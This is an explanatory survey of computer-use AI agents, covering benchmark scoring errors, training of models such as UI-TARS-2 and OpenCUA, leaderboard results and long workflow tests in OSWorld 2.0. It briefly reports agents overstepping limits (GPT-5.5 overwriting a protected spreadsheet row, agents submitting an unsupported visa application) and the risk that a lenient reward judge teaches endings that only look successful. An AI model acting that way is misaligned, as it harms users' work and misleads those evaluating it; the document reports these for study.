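In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reexamined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 others.

The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong:

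| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into broken search engines and puzzles meant to block bots.

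Both kinds of error make scores too low. If an agent officially completed 60% of the OSWorld tasks and its failures included valid work at the sample's rate of 8 in 57, its real success rate would be about 5.6 points higher, before any correction for runs that wrongly passed. This estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the two human groups agreed on only 85.6% of the runs they both reviewed.

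The share of failure verdicts that are wrong may also grow as agents improve, because a better agent solves more of the working tasks but is still marked as failing the broken ones. This could matter most near the top of the leaderboard, where a few tasks separate the agents.

Dong and colleagues sampled no successes, so their audit can't show how often a checker passes bad work, which makes scores too high. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and Zhou in which a success check could accept a superficial sign of a change instead of the change itself. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say whether passing bad work and failing good work cancel out in the scores.

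The audit also sorted the 122 genuine failures by their first decisive mistake. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only nine failures began with a grounding error, so these agents had more trouble noticing that a click had done nothing than finding where to click. Reviewers agreed less about causes than about verdicts.

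### OSWorld-Pro: scoring the steps along the way

A final-state check usually gives a score of zero both to an agent that fails at the start and to one that fails just before the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which an agent can reach only after completing the earlier ones. The tasks use 3.45 applications on average, versus 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

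GPT-5.6 Sol reads the whole run, including the screenshots, and judges which subgoals the agent completed. It agreed with the human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, while a second person agreed on 95.6%. The judge was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, so the final scores use people's decisions about which ones were possible.

Claude Opus 5 completed every possible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, a score that includes no partial credit. It scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The difference does not measure an error in OSWorld, because OSWorld-Pro uses new tasks that are meant to be harder.

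Counting individual subgoals changes the ranking:

| Model | Tasks with every possible subgoal completed | Possible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than either Claude model but finished slightly fewer tasks. If Claude Opus 5 failed each subgoal independently, it would finish only about a quarter of the nine-subgoal tasks. That estimate is far too low. Its failures cluster in certain tasks, partly because one failed subgoal can block later ones.

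MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% on the newer OSWorld-Pro, where Claude Opus 5 scored slightly above 75.2%. M3 scored 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar Linux systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data rarely includes such systems. OSWorld uses one standard Ubuntu desktop, so its score can overstate how well a model will operate a different desktop.

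The runs also contained waste that a check of the final state would not reveal. Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions in a task, though it eventually completed the subgoals. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the OpenAI models tested, scored 74.4% at an average cost of $0.51 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.4 points higher at $9.56.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge could favor OpenAI's models. It ranked four Claude models above itself, which makes a strong preference less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

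### Models that judge from the last screenshot

A model that could judge any run would remove the need to write a script for each task. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, tested a simple version of this idea. They gave five vision-language models the user's request and the final screenshot, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows how often three of these judges agreed with the benchmarks' own verdicts:

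| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

The last screenshot often doesn't show whether the task was done. It may show an edited document but not whether the agent saved it, or a browser window but not the cookies the browser has stored. These judges were also old by 2026, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a current model that can read the whole run would be.

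Judges are scored against the benchmarks' verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. When a checker rejects valid work, a judge that accepts it is marked wrong and looks less accurate than it is. A high failure rate can also make a poor judge look accurate. If agents failed 75% of the tasks, a judge that always answered "not done" would be 75% accurate.

Accuracy counts wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs equally, so it doesn't show whether these judges would raise or lower an agent's score. A judge that passes runs too readily when the final screen looks plausible would raise the score, while one that fails runs without visible proof of every change would lower it.

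Dong and colleagues tested how much their two model judges relied on screenshots by giving them only the written record of each run. One judge changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of runs they identified as wrongly rejected by the checkers fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other, which left more of the agents' scores too low.

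## 2024 to 2026: Models trained to use computers

The first agents tested on OSWorld were general models following instructions in a prompt, and the best completed 12.24% of the tasks. From late 2024, companies trained models specifically to operate computers by taking a screenshot as input and producing a mouse or keyboard action. Researchers call these computer-use models.

In October 2024, Anthropic released the first widely available computer-use model by adding this ability to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its general chat and coding model. A developer's harness sent Claude a screenshot, and Claude replied with a position to click or text to type. In January 2025, OpenAI followed with the Computer-Using Agent, a separate model built on GPT-4o and trained with reinforcement learning. The model worked in a web browser on OpenAI's machines through a product called Operator.

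ByteDance described a similar model that month in *UI-TARS* (2025). The company calls UI-TARS a "native" agent, meaning that one network perceives the screen, reasons and locates the target, whereas SeeAct and its successors divided these jobs among several parts. UI-TARS completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their training data and most of their methods private. Two papers from the following summer explain much more fully how such a model is made. With *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released their recording software, data, code and models. ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the successor to UI-TARS. Both teams trained an existing vision-language model to imitate recorded work, and ByteDance then added reinforcement learning.

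### Recordings with reasoning

Annotators for OpenCUA installed a program that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked on their own computers. The released dataset contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each, and covers more than 140 applications.

One task can produce thousands of tiny mouse and key signals, so a program merges them into clicks, drags and typed strings. It also pairs each action with a screenshot. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the button, and a model trained on that screenshot could learn to click wherever the pointer is. The program therefore uses the last distinct screenshot from before the mouse started moving.

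Directly imitating these recordings hardly worked. A model fine-tuned on about 27,000 of them (including some outside the released set) scored 4.4% on OSWorld, about half the score an agent would get by giving up on every task.

Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning that the recordings lacked. It did this in three roles:

- A reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action and marks mistakes and wasted steps.
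- A generator writes the thoughts that lead to the recorded action. It sees a red marker at the click position and an enlarged picture of the area.
- A summarizer rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each recording.

Training skips the steps marked as mistakes, but the reasoning for later steps can refer back to them, so the model gets examples of noticing and fixing errors. The full method raised the score to 18.5% with the same number of recordings. It also included three screenshots of history and a large share of general text and image data, so the added reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

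ByteDance had also tried adding reasoning to finished recordings, but gave up because nobody could reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking. It then asked annotators to think aloud as they worked. Software transcribed their speech and aligned it with their actions, and a language model cleaned up the text. Some annotators were experts, and others were novices who had to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error or searching the web. The novices' recordings gave the model being trained examples of what to do when it doesn't know the answer.

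The two findings are compatible. OpenCUA didn't need the annotator's real thoughts, only plausible reasoning that fitted the recorded action.

Even good recordings rarely show the situations that a model's own mistakes create, because people seldom get into them, a problem that DigiRL had exposed on phones. ByteDance therefore had annotators supervise the model live, so that the training examples started from screens the model itself had reached. At each step, the current model proposed actions with its reasoning, and the annotator accepted one or wrote a better one.

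The model also generates its own training data. After each round of training, ByteDance has it attempt more tasks. Good attempts go into the next round of supervised fine-tuning, and weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training, where they do less harm.

### Practice in virtual machines

For reinforcement learning, ByteDance ran several thousand Windows, Ubuntu and Android virtual machines, along with browser sandboxes for small web games. The model took an action, received the new screen and continued until the episode ended. ByteDance trained it on three kinds of task: finding information on the web by reading screenshots, operating 690 ordinary websites, and playing games.

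The reward mostly depends on the final result, and each kind of task needs its own way of judging it:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Games | A script reads the score, level or remaining lives from the running game |
| Finding information | A language model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer |
| Operating websites | UI-TARS-2 itself judges the attempt from its full text record and last five screenshots |

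In some cases ByteDance also penalized badly formatted output, or attempts that stopped too early or went on too long.

The website tasks have the least reliable rewards. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, UI-TARS-2 reached an F1 score of 83.8 as a judge. F1 combines the share of its "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes it found. It erred more often by passing failed attempts than by rejecting successful ones, so the model could learn to produce endings that only look successful. ByteDance inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign of this. ByteDance suggests that a failed attempt still contains many correct steps, and that the benefit of rewarding those outweighs the harm of rewarding the mistake. This is plausible, but the report does not test it by training with a more accurate judge and comparing the results.

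The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in small steps. In slightly simplified notation, it maximizes

J(θ) = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Âₜ ) ]

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | context) / π_old(yₜ | context)

Here yₜ is the token the model wrote at position t, as part of a thought or an action. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability when the attempt took place. Âₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much the token improved the expected outcome. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

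The clip function removes the benefit of changing an action's probability too much in one update. If ε_high is 0.3 and a useful action had a probability of 1%, the objective gives no further benefit once the probability passes 1.3%. Clipping keeps training stable but slows the learning of rare actions that turn out to be good, so ByteDance set a higher limit on increases than on decreases.

### Why credit is hard to assign

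Suppose an agent overwrites the wrong file at step 5 of a 60-step task and does everything else correctly. The reward is zero, which doesn't show which step was wrong. Treating all 60 actions as bad would discourage 59 good ones. The same approach would also reinforce every wasted click in a successful attempt.

PPO tries to locate the decisive step with a second model, the value model V, which estimates the chance of eventual success from each point, much as DigiRL did. In the standard formula, without any discount for delay, the advantage is

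Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … , where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If overwriting the file cuts the estimated chance of success from 60% to 20%, δ is −0.4 at that step, and training penalizes the agent for overwriting the file. This works only if the value model's estimates are accurate. In ByteDance's early experiments, they were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards, which pushed training in the wrong direction. To correct this, ByteDance froze the agent, collected attempts, and trained only the value model until its estimates stabilized. Rewards were then higher throughout the main training.

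λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later events affect the credit given to earlier actions. With λ at 0.95, an event 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A single thought can easily take 100 tokens, so the final result would barely affect the credit for an action even a few steps earlier. Setting λ to 1 would give the result full weight for every action, but each action's credit would then also depend on the luck and mistakes that came after it.

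ByteDance adjusts λ to the length l of the sequence:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so credit spreads over about 5% of the sequence in both cases. The value model learns with a separate λ, which keeps its estimates from decaying over long tasks.

GRPO, a simpler method than PPO, has no value model. It compares several attempts at the same task and typically gives every token in an attempt the same credit. In ByteDance's preliminary tests, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards, as expected if training benefits from identifying the decisive step.

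One very long episode can also delay training if each update has to wait for the whole batch to finish. ByteDance avoids this by starting each update once enough episodes have finished and leaving the rest running for a later update.

### What the practice added

The table compares UI-TARS-2 before and after its last round of reinforcement learning. The first three rows show success rates in percent, and the games row shows the average score on a scale where human performance is 100.

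| Test | Supervised training only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| 15 web games | 44.3 | 59.8 |

Most of the practice tasks ran in a browser, so the gains on desktop and phone tasks suggest that the model learned something more general than how to use particular websites. The OSWorld gain was about 17 tasks, but the total effect of reinforcement learning is probably larger, because the supervised version had already trained on attempts by earlier models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

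Gains varied across the 15 games. The score in Infinity Loop rose from 1.6 to 6.1, close to the human score of 6.58, but scores fell in three games. ByteDance attributes the plateaus in some games to limits in the underlying model's reasoning.

As training on websites progressed, the model wrote shorter thoughts and needed fewer steps. According to ByteDance, this happens because a model gets reward as soon as it can predict the right click, so thinking longer doesn't increase the reward.

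Later projects have focused on obtaining practice tasks whose results a program can check. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates such tasks automatically. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), small programs check the results and assign rewards. The developers find each new model's weak areas, then change the examples and practice tasks before training the next one. OpenAI has turned to software companies for harder tasks. Its *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a maker of contract software, whose customers' workflows become training tasks.

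### Agent S3: ten attempts and one choice

Because agents are inconsistent, an agent can also score higher without further training if it tries the same task several times. Wang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model 16 times on OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps. It completed 18.4% of the tasks in a typical run and 39.2% in at least one of the 16. Asked to reopen a closed browser tab, it sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes took the longer and riskier route through the history menu. In other tasks, it failed to click "Save" in one run but clicked it in the next.

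When an agent attempts a task several times, it is hard to recognize a successful attempt without access to the test's checker. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) addresses this with Agent S3, a harness around a general model such as GPT-5. The system attempts the task ten times, each time from a fresh copy of the same starting state. A model briefly describes what the actions in each attempt changed on the screen. A judge model then compares these descriptions and picks one attempt, and only that attempt is scored.

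| Model in Agent S3 | One attempt | Best of ten, chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 together | – | 72.6% |

The benefit of repeated attempts depends a good deal on the judge. With an older judge, WebJudge, GPT-5 Mini scored 50.4% with ten attempts, hardly better than with one. If each GPT-5 attempt had an independent 62.6% chance of success on every task, at least one attempt in ten would almost always succeed. GPT-5's actual score was 69.9%, which means that failures cluster on particular tasks, that the judge misses some successes, or both.

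Ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, plus the cost of the judge. The method also needs a computer that the user can copy and reset, which rules out tasks such as sending email from a real account.

### OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 to August 2026

The repaired version of OSWorld provides the longest comparable record of these models. The table is based on Yutori's copy of the official results. Its dates come from the leaderboard and can be later than a model's release.

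| Date | System | Score | Step limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 28, 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 31.3% | 50 | 1 |
| July 28, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 50 | 1 |
| October 1, 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 100 | 3 |
| October 14, 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% | 100 | 1 |
| October 31, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 | 1 |
| March 8, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 | 1 |
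| April 20, 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | 100 | 2 |
| July 25, 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (also runs code) | 90.2% | 100 | 1 |
| August 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | 1 |

The change of step limit after the first two rows doesn't explain the rise. OpenAI's model scored slightly lower, 30.5%, with 100 steps.

The top two scores come from different kinds of system. Claude Fable 5 used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while the Intelligence-Indeed Agent is a framework around a model and can also run code. A framework can raise a model's score substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in May 2026 inside a code-running framework from the company Pointer. The four-point gap between Fable 5 and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent is therefore weak evidence of which underlying model is better at using a screen. Each system was also run only once, so chance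 could account for part of the gap.

By April 2026, several models had scored higher in a single attempt than the 72.36% that students scored on the original OSWorld. The comparison is inexact because the test was later repaired.

OpenAI's newer models are missing from the leaderboard's main list. OpenAI reported OSWorld-Verified scores of 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4, according to DevStyler. CodingFleet reproduces a table of company-reported scores that lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2% and Fable 5 at 85.0%. The Fable 5 score is within a point of its official result.

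Companies have since moved to newer versions of the test, OSWorld 2.0 and 2.1. They usually report the part that runs without internet access and give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so these scores aren't shares of completed tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these results for version 2.1:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1, partial credit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
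| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on version 2.0. The same model scores seven points higher in Anthropic's table, so comparing two models using figures from different companies could easily introduce an error larger than the gap between the models.

The closest comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, at a twentieth of Fable's cost. Fable's result excludes nine tasks in which a weaker model had replaced it. On this evidence, the two newest models are close, and which one scores higher depends on the test.

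### From separate models back to general ones

By July 2025, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a specialized model, was already well behind Claude Sonnet 4, a general model. Google later moved computer use from a specialized model to a general one. Developers who wanted an agent to operate a screen had needed a dedicated Gemini 2.5 model (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*). In June 2026, Google announced computer use as a built-in tool of its general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*).

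On the August 2026 leaderboard, the top three models that worked through the screen alone were general-purpose. Holo3, a specialist model from the French firm H Company, came fourth, and the next-best specialist scored 55.4%.

General training seems to help even on desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues report that OpenCUA became a better agent when they added mathematics, ordinary text and general image questions to its training, though none of this material involved operating a computer. General models are still trained for computer use, so their lead doesn't show that such training has become unnecessary.

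### How much does size matter?

Zhang and Zhang concluded from Auto-UI that larger models bring little benefit, but the text component of their largest model had only 700 million parameters. OpenCUA's models are much larger, and their scores on OSWorld-Verified rose with size. With a limit of 50 steps, they scored 28% at 7 billion parameters, 34% at 32 billion and 45% at 72 billion.

Part of this rise must come from extra training data rather than model size. The two smaller models learned from the same recordings, though on different training schedules, and the larger one, with more than four times the parameters, scored six points higher. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter model, but it also learned from more recordings and from 8,000 successful or partly successful attempts by another agent, built around OpenAI's o3.

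Without computer-use training, the underlying 32- and 72-billion-parameter models scored 3.9% and 5.0%, so adding parameters alone made little difference. Two 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA models scored 20.6% and 28.2%. The better one started from a newer base model and had more training, and those changes together raised the score slightly more than going from 7 to 32 billion parameters did.

This table compares models of different designs, all with a limit of 100 steps. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token requires.

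| Model | Parameters | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-A3B | 16 billion, about 3 billion active | July 2025 | 17.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 72 billion | July 2025 | 27.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7 billion | July 2025 | 27.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 72 billion | October 2025 | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | 230 billion, 23 billion active | October 2025 | 53.1% |
| Holo3 | 35 billion, about 3 billion active | April 2026 | 80.4% |

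Holo3 scored more than four times as high as OpenCUA-A3B with the same number of active parameters. It beat UI-TARS-2 by 27 points with less than a sixth of the parameters. Earlier, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 matched a UI-TARS model ten times its size.

The standard deviation across Holo3's two runs was 2.2 points, which is small next to these gaps. Its score could still drop on new tasks, because developers have had two years to prepare for OSWorld's single Linux desktop. MiniMax M3's score fell by more than half on OSWorld-Pro's new tasks.

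Larger models have usually scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. DeepMiner-Mano, a specialist model from the Chinese company Mininglamp, scored 40.1% with 7 billion parameters and 53.9% with 72 billion. So Zhang and Zhang were wrong that increasing size improves performance little, at least beyond the small range they tested. But better base models and training raised the score of a model with 3 billion active parameters by far more in about nine months than any increase in size did within a family.

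## 2026: Tasks that take hours, and the choice between clicking and code

By mid-2026 the best agents completed more than 80% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but these tasks are short. The median task on the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026, XLANG Lab published *OSWorld 2.0*, a test with 108 workflows from office work, research, engineering and media production. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original test.

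The agent works on a virtual desktop with access to 31 websites, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. XLANG Lab hosts these sites itself so that the pages are the same for every agent. In some tasks, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do. In others, a necessary fact is missing, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. The simulated user is a language model given only a few facts about the task.

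Trained annotators devised about 90% of the workflows after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. Only a small fraction came from interviews with practitioners, so the tasks may differ from professionals' real work in ways the annotators didn't notice.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and scripts check most of them against the final state of the files and websites. The completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average credit per task, including credit for unfinished work. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints earns 96% for that task but doesn't complete it, so one agent's partial score can't be compared with another's completion rate. Epoch AI attributes the low completion rates to the length of the tasks and the need to finish the whole workflow.

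### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the agent to claim the expenses. The agent has to follow a reimbursement guide, find the receipts in the user's email, check them against the bank account and copy personal details from an earlier claim. These are the main steps of one run:

| Step | Program | What the agent did |
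|---|---|---|
| 9 | Word processor | Read the guide's account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare |
| 97 and 102 | Email | Opened the receipts for two Airbnb stays |
| 139 | Expense system | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost center |
| 249 | Bank | Filtered the transactions and found two flights and the two stays |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a Python script that put the evidence into three documents |
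| 290 | Expense system | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | Expense system | Submitted the claim with five expense lines |

An agent can make several mistakes with even a single receipt. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent must use the total of $2,353.99. An email that arrives during the task also changes the claim, and the agent must ask the user about one inconsistency.

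The agent scored 0.76 because it entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The run counts toward its partial score but not its completion rate.

### The first results

XLANG Lab gave each model up to 500 steps. The table shows the best completion rate for each model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
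|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps, so its failures weren't simply due to running out of steps.

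Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. These percentages are rough because each time band contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks.

Some tasks that people finish quickly were hard for agents. Only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, meaning that the average partial score across five models was above 0.7. In one hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. The agent sees the ad's close button in a screenshot and clicks there, but the button has already moved.

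### Lost rules, guesses and few repairs

When the agents failed, it was often because they lost track of a rule, overlooked new information, guessed a missing fact or submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code. They did worst when they had to find facts that the instruction didn't state, such as the employee number in the expense claim, and keep them up to date.

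In a purchasing task, a manager posts budget and supplier rules in a chat and changes them while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval.

Agents could ask the user questions, but weaker ones rarely did. When a student visa application had insufficient proof of funds, some of them submitted it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem, asked the user about it and checked the corrected certificate before submitting. It still lost some credit because of a fault in the checker.

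No model spent as much as 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. XLANG Lab suggests that more checking and repair would bring large gains, but the figure alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that hasn't noticed a mistake has nothing to repair. (The test also checks for harmful side effects, which the next section covers.)

### Scores since June

By September 2026, the highest partial scores had reached 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). The gap doesn't show which model is better, because OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline, while Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading, according to Steel, which maintains another leaderboard.

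Companies publish completion rates less often. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, measured them on the full set of tasks for two newer models, using their own interface, HCU. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a company that helped develop the test, lists others. These are some of the results for newer models at their highest effort settings, all for runs of up to 500 steps:

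| System | Tasks completed | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | The official result, according to Wang and colleagues |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra with HCU | 32.40% | Full set |
| Claude Opus 5 with HCU | 35.19% | Full set |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | From Snorkel AI's list |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | From Snorkel AI's list |

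Snorkel AI lists two scores for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, 31.43% and 44.33%, without explaining the difference. The scores match 33 of 105 tasks and 43 of 97, so the two runs may have left out different tasks.

On the full set, completion rose from about a fifth of the tasks in June to about a third by October. XLANG Lab released new versions of some tasks and checkers in August, which may account for part of the rise.

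### Dividing work between code and the screen

The models in the June experiments used computers in different ways. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the GUI. Their scores don't show which approach is better, because the models also differ in ability. XLANG Lab's setup may have influenced their choices, since GPT-5.5 had to write Python even for mouse clicks, while Claude used a ready-made computer tool.

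ViperGPT had already used programs to control other models in 2023, but it wrote each program before any part of it ran. Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, used code inside a loop, alongside clicks. Their system has three agents:

- An orchestrator divides the request into subtasks and assigns them, but never operates the computer itself.
- A programmer writes Python or operating-system commands, runs them and corrects them according to the output.
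- A GUI operator clicks and types, working from screenshots.

When the programmer or GUI operator finishes a subtask, another model summarizes what happened. The orchestrator receives the summary with a new screenshot and decides what to do next. The harness clears that agent's history before its next subtask so that old details don't interfere with the new work.

Song and colleagues also ran the system without one of its two workers. The table shows success rates on OSWorld:

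| Version | All tasks | Office programs | Browser, email and video | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 35.73% | 40.88% | 16.17% | 1.14 |
| GUI operator only | 50.68% | 43.50% | 58.80% | 11.20 |
| Both | 60.76% | 64.80% | 66.51% | 10.15 |

Code failed on most browser, email and video tasks, but adding it to the GUI operator raised the success rate in office programs by 21 points. The orchestrator's planning may have helped even more than code. The GUI operator's underlying model scored 31.38% by itself, and the GUI-only version of CoAct-1 scored 19 points higher. Adding the programmer raised the score by another 10 points.

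### Ready-made tools

An agent that writes its own code has to work out how each program stores its data. A developer can save it this work by supplying tested functions. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 such tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to AI applications. At each step, the agent could call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code takes one tool call, compared with at least four steps on the screen.

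The tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4, which was much better at using the screen, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50 steps. The gains may be somewhat smaller in real use because o3 wrote 72 of the 264 candidate tools by solving the test's own tasks, although reviewers then removed those that served only one task.

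Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3%. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes this as the share of tasks on which models used tools, but it measures something else:

TIR = (nₜ + n_g) / (Nₜ + N_g)

Nₜ is the number of tasks where a tool would help, and nₜ is the number of those that the agent completed with a tool. N_g is the number of other tasks, and n_g is the number of those that it completed without one. A failed task therefore lowers the rate even if the agent chose the right tool. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 43.3% of all tasks and had a rate of 36.3%, so it made the right choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed. Its rate is low mostly because it failed tasks, not because it avoided tools.

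More tools can also make an agent perform worse. The harness normally showed the model only the tools for the current program. When it listed all 158, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

### StateAct: reading the file instead of the picture

A spreadsheet cell may display 1,240 because someone typed that number or because a formula calculates it. The two spreadsheets look the same in a screenshot, but only the one with the formula will update when the other figures change. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe the general problem with a function f that turns the computer's state s into a picture:

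f(s₁) = f(s₂) is possible even when s₁ ≠ s₂

Better vision cannot help an agent detect a difference that the screenshot doesn't show. The agent can sometimes reveal a spreadsheet cell's formula by clicking on the cell, but a short program can read the formula directly from the file.

StateAct's main agent works through commands, Python and a file editor, and has no mouse or keyboard. It first finds out where an application stores its data. For web pages, it calls a browser agent that reads the page's structure. It hands a subgoal to a GUI agent when it can't reach something through data, such as a dialog box that scripts can't close.

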